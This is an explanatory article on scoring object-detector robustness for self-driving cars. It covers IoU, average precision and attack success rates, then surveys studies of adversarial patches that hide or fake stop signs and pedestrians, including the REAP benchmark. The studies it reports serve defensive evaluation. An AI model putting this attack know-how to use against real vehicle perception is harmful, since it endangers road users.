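# Measuring how robust object detectors are in driving: hide and create attacks, attack success rates and corruption scores

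## How detections are scored and how they can be made to fail

An object detector takes an image, in a car usually one frame of camera video, and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each labeled with the class of the object inside it, such as "car", "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Image classification is simpler and gives a single label to the whole image. Driving systems rely on detectors to perceive signs, traffic lights, people and other vehicles, and the software that steers and brakes acts on the resulting list. Almost all modern detectors are neural networks that learn from images in which people have drawn the correct boxes by hand.

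A detector is robust to the extent that its output stays correct when its input gets worse. Fog, motion blur and sensor noise degrade the input by accident, while an attacker does so deliberately, for instance with a printed pattern that makes the network miss a sign. In both cases, the detector can miss an object that is there or report one that is not. Measuring these failures requires a rule for deciding when a detection is correct, and the choice of rule affects the result.

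### Boxes, classes and confidence

Each prediction has a box, a class and a confidence score. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, describe the box with four numbers: the two coordinates of its top-left corner, its height and its width. Some models give the centre instead of the corner. The confidence score runs from 0 to 1 and is used to rank the predictions, but boxes with a score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times out of ten.

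A detector proposes many more boxes than it passes to the rest of the car. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works in YOLO v2, a fast detector of the late 2010s. YOLO v2 divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes per frame. Each box has a position and size, a score for whether it contains any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program multiplies the object score by the probability of the most likely class and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the box with the highest confidence where several boxes of the same class overlap strongly. Some newer detectors, such as the transformer-based DETR, don't use this step.

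An engineer chooses the confidence threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more objects. Eykholt and colleagues cite a default of 0.25 for YOLO v2 but used 0.1 in their own experiments. A stop sign with a score of 0.2 would therefore count as detected at their threshold but not at the default, even though the network's output is the same.

### When a detection counts as correct

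A predicted box almost never coincides with the true one to the pixel, so a scorer needs a measure of how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(predicted ∩ true) / area(predicted ∪ true)

Suppose a car fills a true box 100 pixels wide and 60 high, an area of 6,000. The predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 4,800 / 7,200, or about 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the IoU to exactly 0.5.

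The most common overlap threshold is 50%. The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, an annual competition that ended in 2012, required an overlap of more than 50%. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes how the competition matched predictions to true objects. The scorer handles one class at a time and, starting with the most confident prediction, matches each one to a true object that it overlaps sufficiently. A matched prediction is a true positive, an unmatched prediction is a false positive, and an unmatched object is a false negative, or miss. Each object can be matched only once, so five boxes on the same car count as one true positive and four false positives.

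Scoring methods differ in how they handle duplicate detections. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, matches each object to the box with the highest IoU. It attributes this rule to the 2012 VOC challenge, although the challenge's organisers describe matching boxes in order of confidence. In one of the survey's examples, a box with 67% confidence counts as false because a box with 18% confidence has a higher IoU with the same object. Under the organisers' rule, the 67% box would be matched to the object, provided that it reached the overlap threshold.

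From the three counts follow two ratios:

precision = true positives / all predictions

recall = true positives / all true objects

Precision falls when the detector reports objects that are not there, and recall falls when it misses real ones. Unlike a classifier, a detector has no count of true negatives, the cases it rightly rejects, because Padilla and colleagues point out that an image contains an unlimited number of boxes in which a detector rightly reports nothing. The ordinary false-alarm rate divides false alarms by all the cases where an alarm would be wrong, so it has no usable denominator in detection. This matters most for attacks that create objects, since researchers have to choose another denominator for them.

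### Average precision on a scene of four cars

Precision and recall are calculated at a single confidence threshold. The field's standard score, average precision (AP), is the area under the curve obtained by varying the threshold and plotting precision against recall, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*.

A small example shows what raises AP. An image contains four cars, and a detector returns four "car" predictions with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. The prediction at 0.60 is false. The other three each match a different car, which leaves one car unmatched. Each row of the table gives the totals when the confidence threshold is just low enough to admit that row's prediction.

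| Confidence | Verdict | Correct so far | False so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | false | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | correct | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision drops at the false box and then recovers, so the raw curve has a zigzag. Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, remove it with a simple rule: at every level of recall, use the highest precision that the detector reaches at that recall or any greater one. The area under the resulting staircase is the AP, which practitioners call all-point interpolation. In the scene of four cars the precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and 0 beyond that, because no threshold ever recovers the fourth car:

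AP = 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6875

In this scene, the missed car lowers AP more than the false box does. Removing the false box would raise AP by 0.0625, to 0.75. Adding a fifth prediction that found the missing car, even with the lowest confidence, would instead raise AP to 0.90. A safety engineer may or may not weight the two errors this way.

Other conventions give slightly different areas. Until 2009 the VOC challenge averaged the precision at eleven fixed levels of recall (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), which gives 0.682 for the four cars. Its organisers switched to all points in 2010 because the older method was too crude to separate detectors with low scores. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) uses 101 levels of recall, which gives 0.691. Padilla and colleagues show a wider gap, scoring one set of 24 predictions for 15 objects at 26.84% with eleven points and 24.56% with all points.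 Two of those predictions, one right and one wrong, share the top confidence of 95%, and if a program sorts the wrong one first, the all-point score falls to about 22.3%. A difference of two points between studies can therefore come from the scoring code alone.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, but papers use the name inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, use "mAP" only for an average over several IoU thresholds and "AP" for the class average at a single threshold.

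COCO, a dataset of more than 200,000 images with 80 object classes, uses an average of that kind as its main score. Its evaluation computes AP ten times, with the required IoU rising from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and takes the mean. To reach an IoU of 0.95 for the car 100 pixels wide, a box must have a sideways error of less than 3 pixels. Suppose all three correct boxes in the scene of four cars have the IoU of 0.67 from the earlier example. They count as correct at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and as false at the other six thresholds, so the COCO average is 4 × 0.6875 / 10 = 0.275. This is well under half the earlier score of 0.6875, although the detector has found the same three cars.

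The choice between AP at an IoU of 0.5 and the COCO average can also reverse a ranking. In results that Padilla and colleagues collect, YOLO v3 scores higher than one version of Faster R-CNN, a slower two-stage detector, at an IoU of 0.5 (57.9 to 55.5), but lower on the COCO average (33.0 to 34.7). In a robustness test, the COCO average may therefore fall because the detector missed cars or because every box shifted by a few pixels, which in most traffic situations would hardly change what the self-driving car should do. AP at an IoU of 0.5 is much less sensitive to small shifts, so it is a closer measure of whether the detector detected a car at all.

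### Hiding, creating and mislabelling

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but a detector can fail in more ways, which the counts above distinguish. A hide attack makes a detector miss an object that is present, which turns a true positive into a miss and lowers recall. A create attack makes it report an object that is not there, which adds a false positive and lowers precision. A mislabel attack leaves the box in place and changes its class. Because the scorer treats each class separately, a pedestrian labeled "car" counts twice, as a miss among pedestrians and as a false positive among cars.

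*TOG* (2020), a paper on a family of digital attacks, shows all of these on a photograph of a person riding a bicycle. Its "vanishing" attack makes the detector miss both the person and the bicycle. Its "fabrication" attack makes the detector return many imprecise boxes, all with high confidence. Its "mislabeling" attack leaves the boxes the same as on the clean image but makes some or all of the classes wrong. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, by Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), use the same terms, while Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) write of "hiding" and "appearing" attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing*.

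| Outcome | Effect on the counts | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | a true positive becomes a miss | disappearance (Eykholt and colleagues), hiding (Zhao and colleagues), vanishing (*TOG*); also removal, evasion |
| Create | one or more extra false positives | creation (Eykholt and colleagues), appearing (Zhao and colleagues), fabrication (*TOG*); also generation, hallucination |
| Mislabel | a miss in one class and a false positive in another | mislabeling (*TOG*), miscategorization (Nguyen and colleagues) |

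These outcomes overlap more than their names suggest. Eykholt and colleagues count a stop sign as having disappeared if the score for "stop sign" stays below the detection threshold in every box. That includes signs the detector reports as some other object, so some of what one study counts as hiding would count as mislabelling in another. Whether this matters depends on the object. A car will probably brake for a pedestrian labelled "cyclist", but a stop sign with any other label has lost its function. Creating and mislabelling also overlap, because a physical create attack needs a real object in the scene, such as a sticker or a poster, for the detector to mistake for a sign. Winter and colleagues also list attacks that fit none of the three categories, including some that only displace the boxes and some that slow the detector down by overloading it with candidates.

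For a car, hiding and creating objects lead to opposite mistakes. If the detector misses a pedestrian or a stop sign, the braking software cannot react to it unless another sensor or a map supplies the information. The harm depends on timing. Zhao and colleagues use a Queensland government figure of 20 metres for the braking distance of a car at 60 km/h on a dry road. If the detector first detects a stop sign at 15 metres, the car cannot stop in time, even if the sign is detected in every later frame. But a miss in one frame out of thirty probably does no harm. Zhao and colleagues therefore hold that a practical attack must work on most, if not all, frames of a video.

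A created object can make a car brake for no reason. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) opens with an invented scene in which unusually large snowflakes blind the cameras of autonomous cars everywhere and trigger their emergency brakes all at once. The scene involves no attack, but a phantom pedestrian on a motorway could cause the same sudden stop, mainly endangering the vehicles behind. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that created signs could also be used to put a road-sign detector out of service. How long a phantom must last depends on the rest of the system, particularly on how many frames the software waits before braking. The same rate of "successful" frames therefore means something different for a hidden sign than for a created one.

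### Corruptions and attacks

Snow on the lens and an attacker's pattern can both make a detector miss a stop sign, but they test different things. A corruption, such as simulated fog, damages the image without being tailored to the detector. Michaelis and colleagues apply 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, digital effects and weather, each at five levels of severity. The resulting errors show how a detector copes with typical damage of each kind.

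An attack depends on the model. In the definition that Winter and colleagues use, the attacker searches for the change to the image that makes the model's error as large as possible, within a limit on the size of the change. Such a change can ruin the output even when it is too small for a human eye to notice, whereas random noise of the same strength would usually do little. An attack therefore estimates the worst case within the limit. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a better search may find a weakness that a failed attack missed, so test results under attack tend to make the detector look more robust than it is.

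Attacks on object detectors are limited in different ways. A digital attack alters the pixels after the camera has taken the picture, so the attacker needs access to the car's computer or data. A physical attack alters something in the street and has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. The alteration can be faint and spread over the entire image, or conspicuous and confined to a patch.

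Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the tested model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and can at most submit images and observe the outputs. An attacker without full access can try a transfer attack, developing the change on their own model and then trying it on the target in the hope that both share a weakness. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, for example when the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its training data.

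An attack can "transfer" across small or large changes in conditions. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish transfer to another image, another image resolution, a model trained on different data, a model with another backbone (the part of the network that extracts visual features), and an entirely different detection algorithm. Transfer to a different algorithm is often hard to achieve. When Eykholt and colleagues tested a poster that hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 on Faster R-CNN, using outdoor footage, it worked in a clearly smaller share of the frames.

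For a car on the road, the transfer success rate seems more realistic, since manufacturers do not publish their networks, but it is harder to interpret. A low rate may mean that the target is robust, or only that it differs from the model used to develop the attack, in which case an attacker with a more similar model would do more damage. White-box results avoid this ambiguity but assume an attacker with unusual access to the target network.

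### Attack success rate and robustness ratio

Two simple fractions turn these failures into scores. Studies of attacks mostly report an attack success rate (ASR), and studies of corruptions often report a robustness ratio:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

robustness ratio = score on degraded or attacked input / score on clean input

A robust detector has a low ASR and a high ratio. A detector whose mAP falls from 0.40 to 0.20 has a ratio of 0.5. The ASR depends on more unstated choices than the ratio does. An attempt may be an object, an image or a video frame, and Winter and colleagues observe that the meaning of "success" varies so much between papers that their results can't be compared directly.

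The two also differ in how they depend on the confidence threshold. A researcher has to fix a threshold to decide whether an attack has hidden a car, because a car with a score of 0.3 is detected at a threshold of 0.25 and hidden at 0.5. The ratio is usually calculated from AP or mAP, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) classes AP as a "multi-threshold metric", in contrast to counts that hold for one fixed threshold. The VOC organisers asked for confidences so that they could compare detectors over the whole range without deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. That is sensible for a competition between research groups, but a carmaker has to make that decision when setting the threshold, because the car runs at only one at a time.

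AP depends on the order of the confidences, not their absolute level. If fog halved all four confidences in the scene of four cars, to 0.475, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.275, their order would not change. AP would still be 0.6875, which gives a robustness ratio of exactly 1. But with a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector would have reported three of the four cars to the braking software before the fog and would send it an empty list afterwards.

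## Traffic signs with patches: from the first stop-sign videos to the REAP benchmark

Much of the early evidence on physical attacks against detectors comes from stop signs, and the first results were negative. By 2017, researchers knew that some altered images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested whether the same holds for a detector in a car approaching a sign. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car and altered 100 of them with three standard digital attacks (fast sign, iterative and L-BFGS). Given the digital images, the detector YOLO found the sign in at most 3% of the altered close-ups. The team then printed altered and unaltered close-ups on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were smaller than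 real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road.

| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign attack | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

Compared with unaltered prints, the attacks had no visible effect from 1.5 metres. Without that comparison, the iterative method would have looked strong, because YOLO missed 73% of the signs altered with it. From 0.5 metres, two of the three attacks roughly halved the detection rate, which fits poorly with the paper's title. Lu and colleagues concluded that such an attack works only over a narrow range of distances, so a car would still detect the sign in most frames as it approached.

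Meanwhile, Evtimov, Eykholt and six co-authors had made physical stop signs that fooled a classifier. They cropped each picture closely around the sign and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. In a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs. In the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, although the paper supports this only with clips and sample frames, not detection rates.

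Lu and colleagues offered the explanation that a detector has to find its own box and rarely places it exactly. The attacker's pattern therefore reaches the classifying part of the network at varying positions and sizes, and would have to work at all of them. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

### Counting frames without a stop sign

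Eykholt and seven colleagues, whose earlier signs had failed against YOLO, responded in 2018 with Florian Tramèr by testing a poster that covers the whole stop sign and a pair of rectangular stickers that cover part of it. They filmed several seconds of video for each, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and ending when the sign had left the picture. The success rate is the share of frames in which the detector reports no stop sign. They used YOLO v2 as the white-box target and tested whether the attacks transferred to Faster R-CNN.

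| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These figures disproved the idea that attacks could not fool detectors, at least for YOLO v2 at short range. But they are rough, because each percentage is based on 209 to 249 frames, and neighbouring frames from the same approach to the sign are nearly identical. The two detectors also used very different confidence thresholds, 0.1 for YOLO v2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN. A higher threshold makes it easier for a sign to count as hidden, which may be why the indoor poster appears to work as well on Faster R-CNN, which it was not made for.

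The tables also lack a rate for an ordinary stop sign filmed in the same way. Lu and colleagues had noticed that YOLO often misses real signs when they are small in the picture, so it might have missed an ordinary sign in some of the most distant frames too. At close range, YOLO v2 often detected the rest of the sign once the stickers began to leave the picture, whereas the poster kept working because some of its pattern was always in view.

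Eykholt and colleagues also reported a first create attack. They put several copies of a sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called this result preliminary because they had spent much less time on it than on the hide attack. A published sample frame shows four stickers. If one phantom sign is enough for a frame to count, four stickers give the attack four chances per frame, so the rate for a single sticker could be much lower.

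### Hiding and creating signs at different distances

Zhao and colleagues extended the tests to 25 metres and to viewing angles of up to 60 degrees, and measured both kinds of attack on YOLO v3 in the same way. Their basic score is again the share of video frames in which the attack succeeds. They stuck patches on a real stop sign for the hide attack and put up a poster 60 centimetres square for the create attack.

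The hiding attack worked better at longer distances, while the creation attack worked best close up. Averaged over four viewing angles, hiding succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 70% at 10 to 15 metres. With the creation attack, the detector reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and on a sunny day the rate fell quickly beyond 15 metres. The camera has to resolve the poster's pattern for the detector to mistake it for a sign, whereas a distant real sign is already hard to detect and so is easier to hide.

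This means that the 89% may include signs that YOLO v3 would have missed without any patch. Zhao and colleagues also filmed the unaltered sign and found that the detector's performance did not decline much at wider angles, so they could credit the patches with the higher hiding rate at 60 degrees (83%, against 60% from straight ahead). The effect of distance is harder to rule out, because they attribute the falling success at close range to the detector's improving performance. This effect can be large. The older detector SSD could not detect the plain stop sign beyond 15 metres, so the team cut the videos at about 12.5 metres before testing it. Otherwise, every frame beyond 15 metres would have counted as a successful attack.

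The setting also affected the hide attack on YOLO v3. Outdoors, the attack succeeded in 53% of frames when the sign was on its pole and in 76.6% when it had no pole. Cars normally encounter signs on poles, so a test with a loose sign would have overstated the danger.

The two attacks also transferred differently. When the team ran outdoor videos made for YOLO v3 through Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, hiding succeeded in only about 9% of frames but creating succeeded in 56.2%, so a test of hiding alone would have made Mask R-CNN look robust. The team suggests that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which would make a real sign hard to hide and a false one easy to create.

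In the road test, a passenger filmed with a phone as the car started 25 metres from the sign and either drove straight past it or turned left at a crossroads.

| Attack | Straight, 6 km/h | Straight, 30 km/h | Crossroads, 6 km/h | Crossroads, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 75% | 72% | 64% | 60% |
| Create | 63% | 76% | 81% | 78% |

All eight rates lie between 60% and 81%, so the attacks still worked when a real car was moving. The differences between the rates are less informative. At 30 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in 3 seconds, which gives about 90 frames at the usual 30 frames per second, so a single frame changes the rate by about one percentage point.

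### How the best window inflates a rate

Zhao and colleagues report a second score, the success rate in the best 100 consecutive frames filmed from more than 10 metres away. Outdoors against YOLO v3, all their attacks except a patch coloured to blend in with the sign succeeded in more than 50% of all frames, but in more than 93% of the frames in the best window. They sensibly argue that a run of failures lasting 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds, might be enough to make a car act wrongly. But the score from the best window is biased upwards as an estimate of how often an attack works.

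Suppose a 600-frame video shows a car approaching a sign. The detector misses the sign in 95 of the first 100 frames, when it is far away, and in 80, 55, 40, 20 and 10 frames of the following hundreds. The attack's success rate is 300 out of 600, or 50%, over the whole approach, but at least 95% in the best 100-frame window.

The best window would exceed the average even if distance made no difference. If the outcome in each of 900 frames depended on a separate coin toss, the overall average would be about 50%, and the best 100 consecutive frames would typically average about 60%. In real video, the outcome tends to persist for several frames. With one coin toss for every ten frames, the best window would typically reach about 80%. Longer videos raise the figure further because they contain more windows.

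The camera's slow speed also limits how well the score applies to traffic. The comparable videos averaged about 900 frames for an approach from 25 metres to 1 metre, which is slower than walking pace. A 100-frame window lasts 3.3 seconds, and a car at 30 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, so it would pass through the whole stretch between 25 and 10 metres before one window was complete. For a moving car, the share of missed frames within a stated range of distances would be more useful.

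### Subtracting ordinary failures

A raw count of missed frames includes misses caused by the detector's ordinary failures, by the patch covering part of the object, and by the attacker's pattern. Separating these causes requires two controls, one with no patch and one with a blank patch of the same size.

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, used both. They placed a green vase behind a sheet of Plexiglas and tested whether patches on the sheet could hide it from YOLO v2. Three patches carried trained patterns, and the fourth was a plain square of white office paper. By varying the distance, lamp and patch position they obtained 20 conditions, and they recorded 500 frames in each. Their score for a patch P over a set of conditions E is

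S(P, E) = (1 / |E|) × Σ (f∅,e − fP,e) / n

Here f∅,e is the number of frames with a detected vase in condition e without a patch, fP,e is the number with the patch, and n is the number of frames recorded. A score of 1 means the detector always found the vase without the patch and never with it, and 0 means the patch made no difference on average. A negative score means the detector found the vase more often with the patch than without it.

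| Patch | Score |
|---|---|
| Best trained patch | 0.536 |
| Second trained patch | 0.424 |
| White paper | 0.241 |
| Weakest trained patch | 0.135 |

White paper did better than one of the three trained patches. According to the published counts, YOLO v2 missed the vase in 46% of the frames with white paper in front of it and in 22% of the frames with no patch. The difference of 24 percentage points gives the score of 0.241. A study without controls could have reported the 46% as a moderately successful attack. With the best trained patch, the detector missed the vase in 76% of frames, 54 points more than with no patch. White paper alone accounts for 24 of those points, which leaves about 30 for the pattern, if the effects of covering the vase and of the pattern add up.

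In one condition, with the vase one inch behind the sheet under an LED lamp, YOLO v2 never detected the vase without a patch but detected it in all 500 frames with white paper in the centre. Counting only missed detections would therefore give a 100% hide success rate with no patch present. The experiment used one vase in a laboratory, so the figure of 0.241 does not apply to stop signs. The equivalent control for a sign would be blank stickers of the same size and in the same places as the adversarial ones.

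Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, make a similar correction for traffic signs. They group views by conditions such as distance and angle, and for each group B they calculate an attack gain:

AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

The first term is the share of views in which the detector fails with the patch, and the second is the share in which it fails on the same scene without one. If a detector misses a distant sign in 70% of views with a patch and in 60% without, the raw rate is 70% but the gain is 10 percentage points. The attack gain subtracts ordinary failures but not the effect of covering the sign, so a blank patch would also have a positive gain if it hid enough of the lettering.

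### REAP: patches on thousands of real signs

Videos of one or two signs cannot show how an attack performs across a varied road network, and different teams use different cameras and printers and film in different weather. In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built the *REAP* benchmark from 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of road scenes from around the world. A program adds the patches to these real photographs.

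For each sign, the program uses the outline to find reference points on the shape, usually four, and works out how the sign is turned relative to the camera. It then distorts the patch to match and adjusts its contrast and brightness, so that a patch on a shaded sign also looks shaded. The team checked every annotation by eye. To test how realistic the method is, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the printed patches with simulated ones. The full perspective correction placed the corners more accurately than only moving and scaling the patch, with an average error of 1.13 compared with 1.72.

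An attack succeeds in REAP if the detector misses the patched sign or gives it a wrong class, so the benchmark counts some mislabelling as hiding. The success rate covers only signs that the detector found before the patch was added:

ASR = signs detected without the patch but not with it / signs detected without the patch

This denominator also removes ordinary failures, but the result differs from the attack gain. In REAP-S, a simpler version of the benchmark that groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size, Faster R-CNN missed 20.2% of signs without a patch. With a patch of 10 by 10 inches (25 centimetres square), the raw miss rate was 50.5%, the gain was 30.3 percentage points and the ASR was 39.2%.

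Hingun and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO with white-box attacks, using one patch for each class of sign. They set each detector's confidence threshold at the value that best balanced precision and recall on separate data. For comparison, they repeated the attacks on a synthetic benchmark that, like many in earlier work, pastes a drawn sign onto a photograph. Each cell of the table gives the ASR on REAP-S, then the ASR on the synthetic signs.

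| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 39.2% / 73.1% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 28.0% / 56.9% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 56.1% / 88.3% | 52.8% / 91.1% | 38.4% / 72.6% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 82.0% / 99.6% | 86.1% / 100.0% | 83.5% / 96.4% |

Tests on synthetic signs overstated the attack success rate (ASR) in every case, by up to 50 percentage points, and did not reliably show which classes of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explains part of the gap. Leaving out the brightness and contrast correction raised the ASR by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

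The paper's main finding, that existing attacks fail on most images, holds for the smallest patch but not for the largest. In the main version of REAP, which has 100 classes of sign, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the small patch, compared with 4.3% without one. With two large patches it missed 50.0%, while YOLOF missed 72.8% and DINO 62.8%. Hingun and colleagues point out that Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had used patches close to this largest size, so the high rates in the early videos do not contradict REAP's low headline figure. They argue that people would notice such large patches. That may limit how long a patch stays on a sign, but it does not protect cars that pass before the patch is removed.

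Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the detector's training data, worked surprisingly well on the benchmark. With the small patch on REAP-S, it reduced the ASR to 5.1% for Faster R-CNN, 12.7% for YOLOF and 0.1% for DINO. With the largest patches, the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF still lost 53.6% and 64.3% of the signs they had detected, whereas DINO lost only 4.3%. In the main version of REAP, the trained DINO missed fewer signs with small patches (1.8%) than without patches (9.4%). The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognise the patches themselves, and they call for further research before anyone relies on the result.

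### Following one patch through a scene

REAP contains many signs but only one view of each patched sign, so it can estimate how many signs a patch would hide at a given moment, but not whether the patch keeps working as a car approaches. To test this, Yuan and Zhang build a 3D model of a real place from photographs, attach a fixed patch to an object in the model, and render the patched object from new distances and angles. They then map the conditions in which the attack works, which they call its operational envelope.

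They checked the method against printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs, with about 305 photographs per scene. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the real photographs and 45.96% of the matching renderings, but these overall rates are close because errors in the renderings partly cancel out. From 3 metres or more and nearly straight ahead, the real rate was 24.70% and the rendered rate was 42.17%. For close views from 45 degrees or more to the side, the renderings were still far more accurate than flat patches pasted into the picture, which gave a success rate of 59.85% when the real rate was 0.19%. The check used an image classifier, so it does not directly measure how well the renderings predict missed detections.

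For driving, Yuan and Zhang modelled 28 scenes with traffic signs from recordings by the self-driving company Waymo. They tested hide attacks on two more recent detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. The attack gain dropped quickly as the camera moved away from the view they had made the patch for. The drop was also uneven, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way shows the sign at a sharper angle. The two detectors were vulnerable under different conditions, so a test from a single position could rank them wrongly. As with the best window of a video, success in the most favourable view overstates how well a patch works along the road.

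These renderings leave out reflections, motion blur, and changes in weather and lighting. They also test the detector alone, without the lidar, radar or software that combines several frames, so production sign readers can behave differently. Matched photographs taken at real driving distances, with a detector as the target and a blank patch as a control, would settle much of the uncertainty about hide attacks.

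Much less is known about attacks that create signs. The experiments on REAP and in the Waymo scenes covered only hide attacks, so the main measurements of create attacks come from the videos by Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, and were made on detectors from before 2020. REAP's photographs could also be used to test create attacks, but its success rate would need a different denominator because the current one counts only real signs.

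## Hidden pedestrians: what counts as a successful hide attack

Most tests on stop signs had one target, so researchers could count the frames in which the detector missed it. Pedestrians are harder to score because several people may share a picture, their boxes may overlap, and an attack may leave a box around someone's head instead of no box at all. Whether such an attack has hidden anyone depends on what the scorer counts (people, images or frames), how well a box must fit, how confident the detector must be, and which labels are acceptable. The success rate also depends on the total the scorer divides by.

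### A pedestrian with no box at all

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual scores exaggerate how successful attacks on pedestrian detection are. Both mAP and the ordinary ASR treat a pedestrian as missed if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. A patch can cause such a miss by breaking one good box into several small ones or shrinking it to the upper half of the body. In mAP, the leftover boxes also count as false positives. They argue that a car would still brake for such a pedestrian, so the attack has failed.

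Their own score, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), counts a pedestrian as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true box at all. For a true box b and the set D of boxes that the detector predicts on the patched image:

A(b) = 1 if IoU(b, d) = 0 for every box d in D, and 0 otherwise

An image x counts as a success if at least one pedestrian in it is hidden, and PASR is the share of such images:

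Ã(x) = 1 if A(b) = 1 for at least one true box b in x, and 0 otherwise

PASR = (1 / T) × Σ Ã(x)

T is the number of images in which the detector found at least one person before the team added patches. The team then puts a patch on each detected person. The "true" boxes are the detector's own output on the clean image, as is common in patch research. The score therefore excludes any pedestrian the detector missed in the clean image and includes any object, such as a lamp post, that it mistook for a person.

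### How PASR and mAP rank the same patches

Cao and colleagues used PASR to test a new patch attack, P3A, on 11 detectors and nine image datasets. Two of the datasets, INRIA and COCO, contain everyday pictures about 600 pixels wide or smaller. The other seven contain driving images at least 1,200 pixels wide. The team kept only images in which YOLO v3 detected a person, leaving 194 to 7,804 per dataset. They made each patch for one detector, using INRIA pictures, and tried it on other detectors and datasets. On driving images and detectors the patches weren't made for, P3A had an average PASR of 54.7%, compared with 46.1% for T-SEA, the earlier attack it builds on.

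The next table shows results for four of the patches tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. The team made the three adversarial patches for YOLO v2, so using them on Faster R-CNN is a transfer attack. A strong attack has a high PASR and ASR but a low mAP.

| Patch | PASR | ASR | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.1% | 17.0% | 82.5% |
| T-SEA | 26.0% | 32.4% | 53.4% |
| AdvTshirt | 44.9% | 36.5% | 62.9% |
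| P3A | 47.5% | 52.6% | 27.0% |

T-SEA is the second strongest of the 14 attacks the team compared on Faster R-CNN when ranked by mAP, but the weakest when ranked by PASR, at only 3 points above random noise. AdvTshirt makes the detector miss more people than T-SEA does, even at an IoU of 0.5, so T-SEA's lower mAP probably comes from extra false boxes. P3A's lead over AdvTshirt also shrinks from 36 points by mAP to less than 3 by PASR.

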